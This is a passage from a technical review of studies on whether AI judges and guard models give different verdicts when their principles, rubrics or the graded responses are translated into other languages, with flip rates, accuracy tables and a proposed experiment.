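The study compares a literal translation of the principle, T(p), with a localised version, L(p). Both versions are in Japanese, as were the judge's instructions, so the study can't show whether a judge would give different verdicts under English and Japanese versions of the same principle. That would require the English verdict, J(p, x), but the study compares J(T(p), x) with J(L(p), x).

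#### Stable rankings, different verdicts

Eighteen models answered the consultations three times each, and a judge, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers under both versions. The average score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451 with the localised criteria and conversations. The models' rankings also stayed similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so 139 kept their order and 14 reversed it.

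These totals mix two changes, because the physicians localised 35 of the 79 conversations as well as the criteria. The models answered a different question in those 35 cases, so a changed verdict could come from the new answer. Hisada and colleagues therefore measured flips only in the other 44 cases, where the conversation was unchanged and the judge could grade the same responses twice.

| What changed in the criterion | Flip rate |
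|---|---|
| Nothing (re-grading noise) | 7.3% |
| Another Japanese wording, with no change of substance | 10.7% |
| Replaced terms, or a specialist's rewrite | 17.8–19.1% |
| Content reworked for Japan | 25.5% |
| Later changes by reviewing physicians | 28.3% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% |

Subtracting the noise from the overall figure leaves 10.4 points. This is approximate because Hisada and colleagues measured the noise on 183 unchanged criteria, which may be easier or harder to judge than the modified ones. The 95% intervals are still far apart, at 16.2% to 19.1% for modified criteria and 5.9% to 8.8% for noise.

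One consultation from Brazil concerns acute chest pain. The translated criterion, worth nine points, required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 responses met it. The localised criterion requires Japan's number, 119, and 48 of the responses met it. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. The translation was accurate, so neither back-translation nor a linguistic review would have found an error. A model trained on the translated criterion could have earned the nine points only by giving a Japanese-speaking user Brazilian numbers.

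Such errors barely change the rankings because they affect most models at once and partly cancel out within a case. The average score on the 44 unchanged conversations rose by 0.018, with an interval that includes zero. The average on the 35 localised conversations rose more, by 0.040, but that figure includes the effect of new questions and new answers. As in Yorke's reruns, many feedback labels changed even though the totals were stable.

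#### Rewording and source errors

The row for a different Japanese wording is probably the most relevant to a principle that names no institution, such as "choose the response that least invades privacy". The flip rate in that row is only 3.4 points above the noise. In a separate analysis, Hisada and colleagues found that the share of criteria met fell by just 0.8 points where only the wording had changed. They conclude that stylistic edits don't affect grading, but that is too strong, because flips in both directions would also produce a net change close to zero.

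Adapting criteria to Japan does not account for all of the 17.7%. Roughly a third of the 67 items that reviewers flagged were already faulty in the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions, which is good advice. Another rubric both rewarded and penalised the same suggestion about skipping a dose. Only about five of the 67 problems came from the translation, and about eighteen came from the AI's localised drafts. A faithful translation keeps the original's mistakes, so a judge can apply the same faulty criterion consistently in every language.

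The physicians had the final say, but they kept most of the AI's work. Specialists adopted its draft for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Both reviewers then approved 93.6% without changes. Their raw agreement was 93.7%, but Cohen's kappa was close to zero because they approved nearly everything. The approvals are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a reviewer would spot a bad criterion. The reviewers did catch five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions. These were easy to mistake for localised text because they included Japanese details, such as the name of a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

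The study used only one machine translation and relied mainly on one judge, and its 79 consultations aren't a random sample of HealthBench. The main judge agreed with the physicians' final verdicts more than individual physicians agreed with one another (0.85 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the physicians had graded responses only under the localised criteria. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict as the first on 86% of items, and its verdicts showed almost the same average effect of localisation.

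The flip rates would be a poor guide to how judges apply a general constitution, because medical criteria are full of phone numbers, drugs and guidelines that vary by country. But they show why a developer has to keep translation and localisation apart. If the physicians replace Brazil's emergency numbers with Japan's 119, the judge should change its verdict, and a test shouldn't count that as inconsistency. The same kind of flip is a fault when it happens because someone swapped *privacidad* for *intimidad* without noticing. Whoever prepares the Japanese or Spanish version therefore has to record which changes of content were deliberate, and the developer has to decide which version governs when they conflict.

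## Changing only the language of the principle

An AI judge may apply the Spanish version of a rule differently from the English one, even when the translation is faithful. Several recent experiments with rubric criteria and policy rules come close to isolating this effect, but most also translate the instructions around the rule, so they measure the combined effect of both changes.

### Korean and English criteria

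The best-controlled test is Han and Kim's *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026). It used twelve criteria for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation, each written in Korean and English. Six low-cost models judged the same Korean conversations under each version. The conversations were 60 dialogues translated from English and 144 short cases constructed for the test. For each criterion, the judge answered "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

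Each criterion also came in four phrasings. One is a plain requirement, for example that the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. Another is the equivalent double negative, that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. The other two add an exception, one as an "if" clause at the start and one as a separate sentence at the end.

Switching between Korean and English changed 10.8% of verdicts on the plain requirements and 15.0% to 15.7% on the other phrasings. Han and Kim don't report how often verdicts changed when the same case was rerun, but they ran 36 of the constructed cases three times and give Fleiss' kappa across the runs, which sets an upper limit on that rate. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 1/3, so two runs can differ on at most (1 − κ) × 2/3 of the items.

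| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the language | Maximum repeat noise | Minimum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.9% | 1.9% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 3.3% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 6.9% | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 4.2% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.9% | 17.5% | 3.4 points |

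The subtraction is approximate because the reruns covered only a small part of the material. Still, noise doesn't explain the changed verdicts of any of the six judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, hardly ever changed its verdict on a rerun but did so on about one item in eight when the criteria changed language.

In the same data, replacing a plain requirement with its double negative changed 12.1% of verdicts in English and 14.1% in Korean. Translating a plain requirement therefore changed no more verdicts than rewording it as a double negative in English. Developers have about as much reason to worry about convoluted sentences in the original constitution as about its Korean version.

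Double negatives caused particular trouble in Korean. In 25 cases on the criterion about a closing summary, a judge gave different verdicts to the plain and double-negative versions in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the verdict on the Korean double negative differed from the other three. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then returned "violated". That verdict is clearly wrong, even without a human label. For most of the other flips, Han and Kim can't say which verdict was right, because they collected no human judgments.

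A Korean prompt also led the judge to write its one-sentence rationale in Korean, which might have caused the flips by itself. To check this, Han and Kim asked for verdicts without a rationale. Judges from different companies still agreed with one another more under the English criteria (average Cohen's kappa of 0.71) than under the Korean ones (0.55), so the language of the rationale can't be the whole explanation.

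The main weakness is that Claude wrote all the criteria in both languages, translated the dialogues and compared the back-translations. No Korean speaker reviewed the material before the test, so some flips may come from awkward Korean.

### English and Farsi policies

Mozilla.ai (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested guard models on chatbot answers to questions that asylum seekers might ask, such as whether to unlock a phone for the Croatian authorities. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) each answered 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three guard models then checked each of the 180 answers under an English policy and again under its Farsi translation. One rule in the policy requires answers to medical, legal or mental health questions to recommend consulting a professional.

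Glider, which grades from 0 to 4, gave discrepant scores to 36% of Gemini's answers, 40% of GPT-4o's and 53% of Mistral's. For FlowJudge, which grades from 1 to 5, the rates ranged from 0% to 3.3%. GPT-5-nano, which decides only whether an answer complies, had rates from 10% to 21%.

These figures don't show which guard model is most consistent, because Mozilla.ai counted every change of verdict for GPT-5-nano but only gaps of two points or more for Glider and FlowJudge, to exclude small differences in scoring. A very small shift in the judge's assessment can flip a borderline answer from "complies" to "violates", while a discrepancy on Glider's scale requires a shift of half the scale. The true rate at which Glider's grades changed is at least as high as the reported rate, and probably higher.

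The threshold matters even more for FlowJudge, a lenient grader whose averages ranged from 4.16 to 4.96. An answer with a grade of 5 has to fall to 3 before the change counts as a discrepancy. Mozilla.ai warns that the stable scores may reflect leniency, but its averages show that FlowJudge's grades weren't stable. Mistral's 30 English answers averaged 4.20 under the English policy and 4.86 under the Farsi one, a total rise of about 20 points. Only one of Mistral's 60 answers moved by two points or more, and it can account for at most four of the 20. The others moved by at most one point each, so at least 16 of the 30 English answers must have received a different grade, although Mistral's discrepancy rate is 1.7%.

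Mozilla.ai ran GPT-5-nano three times and averaged the discrepancy rates. The averages still include random variation between runs, and Mozilla.ai doesn't report how often verdicts changed from run to run under the same policy. It ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, for lack of time and memory.

For a human baseline, one of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, graded every answer. She graded each answer once, not once under each policy, on the grounds that the two texts mean the same thing. This is a sensible way to measure the quality of the answers, but it assumes, without testing, that a bilingual person would grade consistently under both policies.

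The human grades suggest that which policy worked better depends on the guard model. Glider was stricter than the human, and its scores were closer to hers under the English policy in five of six groups of answers. Under the Farsi policy, it often criticised answers for names and terms that they didn't contain. The human rejected 7 of the 180 answers, while GPT-5-nano rejected 29 under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one, so its count was closer to hers under the Farsi policy.

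### Judges that move in opposite directions

Translation can make one AI judge stricter and another more lenient, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every judge. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models inspect software written by AI coding systems and decide whether it met 365 requirements across 55 tasks. They translated the requirements and the judge's instructions into Arabic, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi but kept the software the same. Native speakers reviewed the translations.

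GPT-4o marked an average of 44.7% of a task's requirements as met in English, but only 26.2% in Arabic. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 35.2% in English to 51.7% in Arabic. A developer comparing the two judges would find GPT-4o more generous in English and Gemini 3 Flash more generous in Arabic.

These net changes also set a minimum for the flip rate. GPT-4o's verdicts must have changed on at least 18.5% of an average task's requirements, and on more if some changed from "not met" to "met". Its Hindi average of 44.0% is close to its English average, so the minimum for Hindi is near zero.

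Part of the effect may arise when the judge searches the project for evidence, before it reaches a verdict. The prompts for that search were also in the target language, so an Arabic prompt may have led GPT-4o to different files. If so, it wasn't applying the two versions of a requirement to the same material.

Mahmood and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on 20 of the tasks with the requirements still translated but the judge's instructions in English. In Hindi, the average share of requirements met was 42.8% with Hindi instructions and 23.2% with English ones. In Arabic, it was about 24% either way. The requirements were the same in both Hindi runs, so the difference of almost 20 points came from the language of the instructions. Researchers who translate the rule and the instructions together may therefore mistake an effect of the instructions for an effect of the rule.

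Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found on a larger scale that the same change raised one model's grades and lowered others'. Four open models used a 1-to-5 scale to grade translations, summaries and answers in 27 languages. People had written most of these texts as reference answers. When the researchers translated the instructions, rubric and grade descriptions into the language of the text being graded, the average grade given by Gemma 3 rose by 0.83, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. The averages for two Qwen models fell by 0.20 and 0.10.

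The rise for Gemma is probably weak evidence about the effect of translation. With the basic English prompt, Gemma gave human-written reference answers an average grade of only 2.29, far below the other judges. Its grades were normal with other types of prompt, so the translated prompt may have avoided whatever went wrong with the basic one.

The drop in Aya's scores is harder to dismiss. Its average fell by 2.16 in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.19 in Persian, though it rose by about 0.2 in Spanish and French. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, and Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that poor prompts may explain part of the effect.

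They also compared the grades with human ratings of translations involving African languages. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Translating the instructions from English lowered Aya's correlation from 0.33 to 0.22 but slightly raised the correlations of the other three judges, with Gemma's going from 0.41 to 0.46. So translated instructions are not always worse, even in languages where the judges are weak.

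### Policies in ten African languages

A changed verdict may be an improvement, so some researchers measure accuracy directly. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) does this for guard models. It starts from questions written by African experts in fields such as health, law and religion. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote two conversations for each policy, one that complies with it and one that breaks it. The team then translated everything into ten African languages with Google Translate, and 2,307 test items remained after quality checks.

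The guard models judged each African-language conversation under the English policy and under its translation. This is the comparison between J(p, T(x)) and J(T(p), T(x)). Abdullahi and colleagues report F1, which combines two rates. Precision P is the share of flagged conversations that really break the policy, and recall R is the share of policy-breaking conversations that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

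A perfect guard model scores 100 on this scale. Five of the fifteen models in the study have built-in safety categories, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model applies a written rule. The other ten apply the policy in the prompt.

| Model | F1, English policy | F1, translated policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8B) | 67.8 | 75.4 | +7.6 |
| Qwen-3.1 (8B) | 68.7 | 71.8 | +3.0 |
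| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 83.1 | 80.6 | −2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.4 | 75.4 | −6.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84.9 | 78.3 | −6.6 |
| Qwen-3.1 (32B) | 80.9 | 73.3 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 77.3 | 69.7 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 87.6 | 76.5 | −11.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.3 | 64.6 | −15.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 81.5 | 52.0 | −29.5 |

Eight of the ten models did worse with the translated policy, and the mean change was −7.6 points. Without gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whose score collapsed, the mean change was −5.2. Both 120B models lost more than their 20B versions. DynaGuard, a guard model designed to apply whatever policy its user writes, was the clear exception. It and the small Qwen model were the only two that improved, and they also had the lowest scores with the English policy.

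Some of the loss may come from bad translations, because a policy could pass the quality checks and still contain a mistranslated rule. Before those checks, an AI scorer rated the translated conversations at 92 or more out of 100 on average in each of the ten languages. The policies scored much lower in some languages, averaging 43 in Igbo, 49 in Nyanja and 54 in Yoruba. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every item whose policy or conversation scored 70 or below, which cut Igbo from 388 items to 98 and Nyanja from 144 to 39. They chose the cutoff with the help of one native speaker in each of four languages, who reviewed 20 items.

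Swahili is a useful check on translation quality, because its translated policies averaged 93 and the filter removed none of its items. Among the models that Abdullahi and colleagues examined by language, the error rate in Swahili was 19% with the English policy and 24% with the translated one. The loss is smaller than some in the table but still present, which suggests that translation quality isn't the only cause.

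The F1 scores don't show how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Pairwise choices with translated rubrics

A translated rubric seems to do less damage when the judge chooses between two responses, which is the task closest to labeling in constitutional training. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges, also called mR3, on material in 72 languages. They evaluated the judges on a benchmark in 23 languages, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right answer is known. They tested each judge with the instructions and rubric in English, then in the language of the responses, with the judge reasoning in English both times. In a third condition, the judge also reasoned in the language of the responses.

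| Judge | English rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, translated-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.6% | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4% | 87.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.0% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 89.1% | 89.2% | 87.7% |

Translating the rubric lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and the two strongest judges lost no accuracy. Changing the language of the reasoning lowered accuracy more in every row, so experimenters have to control the reasoning language separately.

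Some losses were larger than the averages. When the rubric changed language, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.7% on the benchmark's safety questions, but only by a point on the reasoning questions. Its overall accuracy in Persian fell by six points. A constitution contains many principles about safety, so the overall average may be too optimistic for this judge.

Equal accuracies also don't show that the judge made the same choices. If a judge is right on a share a of the pairs in one condition and b in the other, and both are above one half, its flip rate can be anywhere from |a − b| to (1 − a) + (1 − b). It is highest when the judge's mistakes in the two conditions fall on completely different pairs. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 89.0% of pairs in both conditions, so up to 22% of its choices could have changed. The true figure is probably much lower, because some pairs are hard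 in any language, but Anugraha and colleagues don't report it.

Graded judgments can also be more consistent when the instructions are in English. According to Han and Kim's summary, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this when it compared English and translated rubrics for judges trained on English, Spanish and Basque data.

### Do judges favour matching languages?

A judge may give better grades when the grading criteria and the response are in the same language. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Judging the Judges*, a study of how the choice of judge affects a model in training, with the trained models evaluated on HealthBench. In an exploratory check, English responses to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish responses under the original English criteria. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average grade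 of the Spanish responses. They then restricted their evaluation to English, because scores in other languages might partly reflect whether the response and the criteria were in the same language.

They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simpler explanation is that the Spanish criteria made the judge more generous to every response. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have to grade English responses under the Spanish criteria as well, and they don't mention doing so.

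The Farsi experiment includes all four combinations. The table shows Mozilla.ai's results averaged over the three models that wrote the answers, except for GPT-5-nano, where it shows the total over the three.

| Guard model and measure | Language of answers | English policy | Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge, average grade (1 to 5) | English | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| FlowJudge, average grade (1 to 5) | Farsi | 4.64 | 4.71 |
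| Glider, average grade (0 to 4) | English | 2.43 | 1.69 |
| Glider, average grade (0 to 4) | Farsi | 1.79 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5-nano, answers rejected out of 90 | English | 18 | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano, answers rejected out of 90 | Farsi | 11 | 13 |

If judges favour matching languages, switching to a Farsi policy should help Farsi answers more than English ones. Only Glider fits this pattern, as its grades fell less for the Farsi answers (by 0.25) than for the English ones (by 0.74). FlowJudge raised its grades more for the English answers, though the Farsi answers had less room to rise. GPT-5-nano became more lenient towards English answers and slightly stricter towards Farsi ones.

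On Han and Kim's constructed cases, judges agreed with one another more under English criteria than under Korean criteria, even when the conversation was in Korean. The advantage of English criteria, measured in kappa, was 0.20 for English conversations and 0.13 for Korean ones. Matching the language of the criteria to that of the conversation therefore seems to help, but not enough to make Korean criteria the better choice for Korean conversations. Higher agreement among judges isn't the same as a higher grade, and none of these results establishes a general preference for matching.

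### The missing experiment

A search of recent preprints found no study that translates a constitution's principles and compares the resulting pairwise choices. The mR3 experiment comes closest, but its rubrics are for general tasks and were mostly written by a language model, and it reports accuracy rather than how often verdicts flip. The best evidence on flips comes from verdicts on single responses, which are more sensitive to a shift in strictness than pairwise choices. Han and Kim's 10.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often choices would flip under a principle such as "choose the response that least invades privacy".

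Much of the material for such a study already exists. A researcher could take sixteen of the 185 principles that Kyrychenko and colleagues tested, along with their conversations, and five languages that differ in how well models know them. The experiment would then have these parts:

1. **Principles.** Two translators work independently on each principle, and speakers of the language check both versions. The researcher also prepares a second English wording of every principle, with the same meaning.
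2. **Responses.** Each principle has 1,000 pairs of responses, in English and in each of the other languages. A few pairs contain two equivalent responses, so that any stable preference reveals a bias.
3. **Judging.** The judge chooses under all four combinations of principle and response language. It sees every pair in both orders and does everything twice.
4. **Instructions and reasoning.** In the main run, the surrounding instructions stay in English and the judge gives only its choice, with the probability of A and B. On a smaller sample, the researcher translates the instructions and then, separately, asks for reasoning in each language.
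5. **Human choices.** Native speakers who have seen only the translated principle apply it to some of the same pairs.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) recommends several of these checks for any multilingual study of judges, including swapping the order, using equivalent responses and reviewing the translations.

The main run is large but feasible. With one version of each translation, every pair has 16 language combinations, one all in English and three for each of the other five languages. Two orders and two runs make 64 judgments per pair, or about a million for the 16,000 pairs. Mehrabi and colleagues collected a similar number, 1.07 million grades. For one principle in one language, 1,000 pairs would give a reasonably precise answer. If 8% of choices changed with the language and repeat noise were 5%, the estimated excess of 3 points would have a margin of error of about 2 points.

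The most informative comparison may be with the second English wording. Suppose translating the privacy principle into Spanish changes 8% of the judge's choices, and rewording it in English also changes 8%. The judge would then be sensitive to wording in general, and a developer would gain little by keeping the constitution in English. If the rewording changed only 5%, no more than rerunning the judge with the original wording, the extra changes in Spanish would come from the translation or from how the judge handles Spanish. The second translation would help to separate these, because a poor choice by one translator should affect only one of the two Spanish versions.

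The probabilities would also show how far each label moved, and the human choices would show which label to keep. If Spanish speakers applying the Spanish principle agree with the judge's Spanish verdicts, then the English labels depart from what the translated principle means to its readers.

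## Changing the language of the responses

A developer who keeps the constitution in English still has to judge conversations in Chinese, Hindi or Yoruba, so the response-language effect is the one that matters. Fu and Liu measured it with verdicts on single responses. Researchers have also tested it with choices between two responses, and more thoroughly than they have tested translated principles.

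### English, Chinese and a mixture

Shaojie Yin's *Does the Judge Prefer English?* introduces Judge-LS, a test built from the 419 items of an existing benchmark. Each item has an instruction and two responses, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve all the mistakes in the responses. Four judges chose the better response or a tie for each version, with the responses shown in both orders. They also compared the better English response with its Chinese translation, making 13,408 judgments in total.

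| Judge | Changed, English to Chinese | Changed, English to mixture | Changed when the English responses swapped places | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 77.9% | 71.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 89.5% | 86.5% |

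Translating an item into Chinese changed 12.7% of verdicts on average, and swapping the two English responses changed 12.1%. The second figure can't be subtracted from the first, because Yin compared the English and Chinese verdicts with the responses in the same order, so a steady preference for the first position wouldn't change the verdict. But a choice that depends on the order is probably a close call, and close calls also tend to change on a rerun. Yin ran each judgment only once, so the share of verdicts that would change on a rerun alone is unknown.

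The change in accuracy gives a better idea of how much of the flip rate is due to language. If a judge were equally noisy and equally accurate in both languages, about as many verdicts would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, 14.1% of verdicts changed between right and wrong in Chinese, and accuracy fell by 6.2 points, so about 10% of verdicts must have changed from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 3.0 to 6.2 points across the four judges and both translated versions, which is hard to explain by noise. The remaining 7 to 10 points of each flip rate could be noise, or effects of language that cancelled out.

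Yin's significance tests reject an even split in all eight comparisons, but they treat the two orders of an item as independent judgments, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

Some of the loss probably comes from bad translations. An automatic check flagged 19 items, mostly because the text had become much shorter or the numbers had changed. Removing them lowered the average flip rate from 12.4% to 11.2%. The judges must therefore have changed more than a third of their verdicts on the flagged items. The check couldn't find subtler faults, such as a translation that corrects the mistake in the worse response, and no bilingual reader checked the full set.

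Yin doesn't state whether the judge's own instructions were in English throughout. The language of the instructions may matter little for some judges. When Liu and colleagues translated Jev's instructions, its accuracy on pairs of responses fell only from 67.4% to 67.0%. But the language of the instructions mattered a lot for GPT-4o in Mahmood and colleagues' Hindi test.

Mixing Chinese and English made the order of the responses matter more. Swapping the two responses changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixture. For Gemini, the rate rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in the mixture. People who write about software in Chinese often keep the English terms, so a judge scoring real conversations will receive this kind of text. Judging each pair in both orders is especially worthwhile for such text.

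### Translation compared with rewording

Judge-LS has no reworded English version, so it can't show whether the judges react to Chinese specifically or to any change of wording. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared translation with rewording in English for yes/no verdicts on single responses. They translated the material with Google Translate. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite, in ten ways each, its own English answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as credit and hiring. The judges' instructions stayed in English.

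The table shows how often a judge gave matching verdicts on two versions of the same answer, averaged over the six judges.

| Criterion | Across six languages | Across English rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Helpfulness | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Safety | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Warnings | 92.6% | 87.1% |
| Explanation | 89.3% | 69.2% |

Rewording the answer in English did more damage than translating it on every criterion, and in 34 of the 36 combinations of judge and criterion. At first sight, translation is the smaller problem.

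However, the rewordings were drastic. One cut the answer to a sentence or two, while others made its recommendation more enthusiastic or more cautious. A good judge may have to say that the original answer explains its decision and the short version doesn't. This probably accounts for much of the 20-point gap on explanations. The gap on safety is only about a point. Both columns also include random variation between runs, because the judges ran at their default temperature, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues report no reruns that would measure it.

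Translating these answers seems to have changed verdicts no more than rewriting them freely in English did. Han and Kim found a similar result for reworded and translated criteria. A better control would be an English rewrite that stays as close to the original as a good translation does.

Some of the flips were improvements. One answer predicted that a loan applicant in Nairobi would have a credit score between 700 and 750, with no warning about the estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because of the missing warning. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. When Liu and colleagues used exam questions, Jev's English verdict was usually right, but that can't be assumed for a criterion like safety.

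### More languages

Chinese is one of the languages that models know best. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges in English and 14 other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. It used 11,478 exam questions that professional translators had put into every language, so translation errors are less of a worry than in Judge-LS. The judge chose between the right answer and a wrong one, with instructions in English not to consider the language of the answers.

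When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama-3.3-70B and one of the Qwen models were close to guessing in the two African languages. The amount of training text alone can't explain these differences, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more training text. Zhou and colleagues suggest that similarity to English may also matter.

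They also translated the question and the answers separately. Translating only the answers usually lowered accuracy more than translating only the question.

The differences between languages were small in maths and engineering and larger in psychology, business and economics. A principle about privacy or respect is probably closer to the second group, so a judge's consistency on maths questions is a poor guide to how consistently it would apply a constitution. But exam questions test what the judge knows, and a judge that fails to recognise the right answer in Yoruba may still be able to tell which of two Yoruba responses is ruder.

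Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) covered more ordinary conversations in an older test, *M-RewardBench*. They translated about 2,900 pairs of responses into 23 languages and otherwise kept the English benchmark's settings. Language models prompted to act as judges were about 3 points less accurate on average than in English. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 79.2% to 82.9% across the languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) also found that each judge's accuracy on pairs varied by only about five points across languages, even where its pointwise scores shifted a lot.

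Even so, none of the models that Gureja and colleagues tested always chose the same response in another language as in English. Most disagreements were in general chat rather than in reasoning or safety, where one response is more clearly right. Better translations also improved the results, so a test with poor translations will make the judge look worse than it is.

Models trained specifically to score responses did much worse, losing more than 8 points on average. The preference model in Bai and colleagues' method is of this type, so even if the judge labels a Hindi pair exactly as it labels the English original, the preference model trained on those labels may score the two pairs differently. The problem may be smaller in stronger models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared scores for the same responses in ten languages and found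 that the better models were also more consistent.

### Pairs in two languages

A model sometimes answers a Swahili question in English. If it also gives an answer to the same question in Swahili, the judge has to compare responses in two languages. A judge that favours English would then reward the model for not using the user's language.

The Judge-LS comparisons between an English response and its own Chinese translation should all be ties. DeepSeek called a tie 97.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 95.6%, Gemini 92.6% and Claude Haiku 82.3%. When the judges picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

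Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for most of their judges. They paired an English answer with one in another language and varied which of the two was right. Let a be the judge's accuracy when the right answer is in English, and b its accuracy when the right answer is in the other language. They define the preference for English as a − b. If each case is equally common, the share of choices that go to the English answer is

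½[a + (1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b)

For example, if a is 80% and b is 60%, the judge picks English 60% of the time, when it should be 50%.

When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, despite the instruction to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, the results depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English almost everywhere, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, nearly always favoured the other language. GPT-5.1 judged each pair in only one order because of the cost, so its results may partly reflect a preference for the first or second answer.

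These findings don't necessarily conflict. Yin's judges could call a tie between two answers with the same content, while Zhou and colleagues made theirs choose between different answers. A slight preference for one language may disappear when ties are allowed. Constitutional training is closer to the forced choice, since the judge has to divide its probability between A and B. A judge that would call a tie if allowed might still give the English response a slightly higher probability.

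### Do judges just prefer predictable text?

A judge may favour English because English text is more predictable to it. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

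An answer can also have a high perplexity because the judge would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues first asked the judge to answer each question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the two exam answers in the judge's style. They calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

Judges did tend to prefer the more predictable answer, but the correlation was weak, at around −0.3 to −0.4, which means that perplexity accounts for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Zhou and colleagues then compared two statistical models of the judge's preference, one using only the difference in perplexity and one that also included the language of the answer. Adding the language improved the predictions, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

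Predictability is therefore only part of the explanation. The size of that part is uncertain because the perplexity measurements were noisy, and noise in one factor makes the other look more important. The improvement could also occur without a bias against Yoruba. If the judge can't read Yoruba well, its preferences would be less reliable, and the language of the answer would help to predict those too.

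In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o showed little preference for machine-translated text in high-resource languages but a much stronger one in low-resource languages. They had GPT-4o choose between text written by a person and the same text after machine translation into another language and back, using 200 examples in each of 30 languages. They counted a choice only if GPT-4o made the same one when the order of the two texts was swapped.

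This bias shouldn't favour either side when both responses are translations. But a judge may handle translated Yoruba differently from the Yoruba that people write, so a good result on translated pairs may not hold in real conversations. The bias is unlikely to explain why the judges in Judge-LS leaned towards Chinese translations, since Chinese is a high-resource language.

### Responses written in each language

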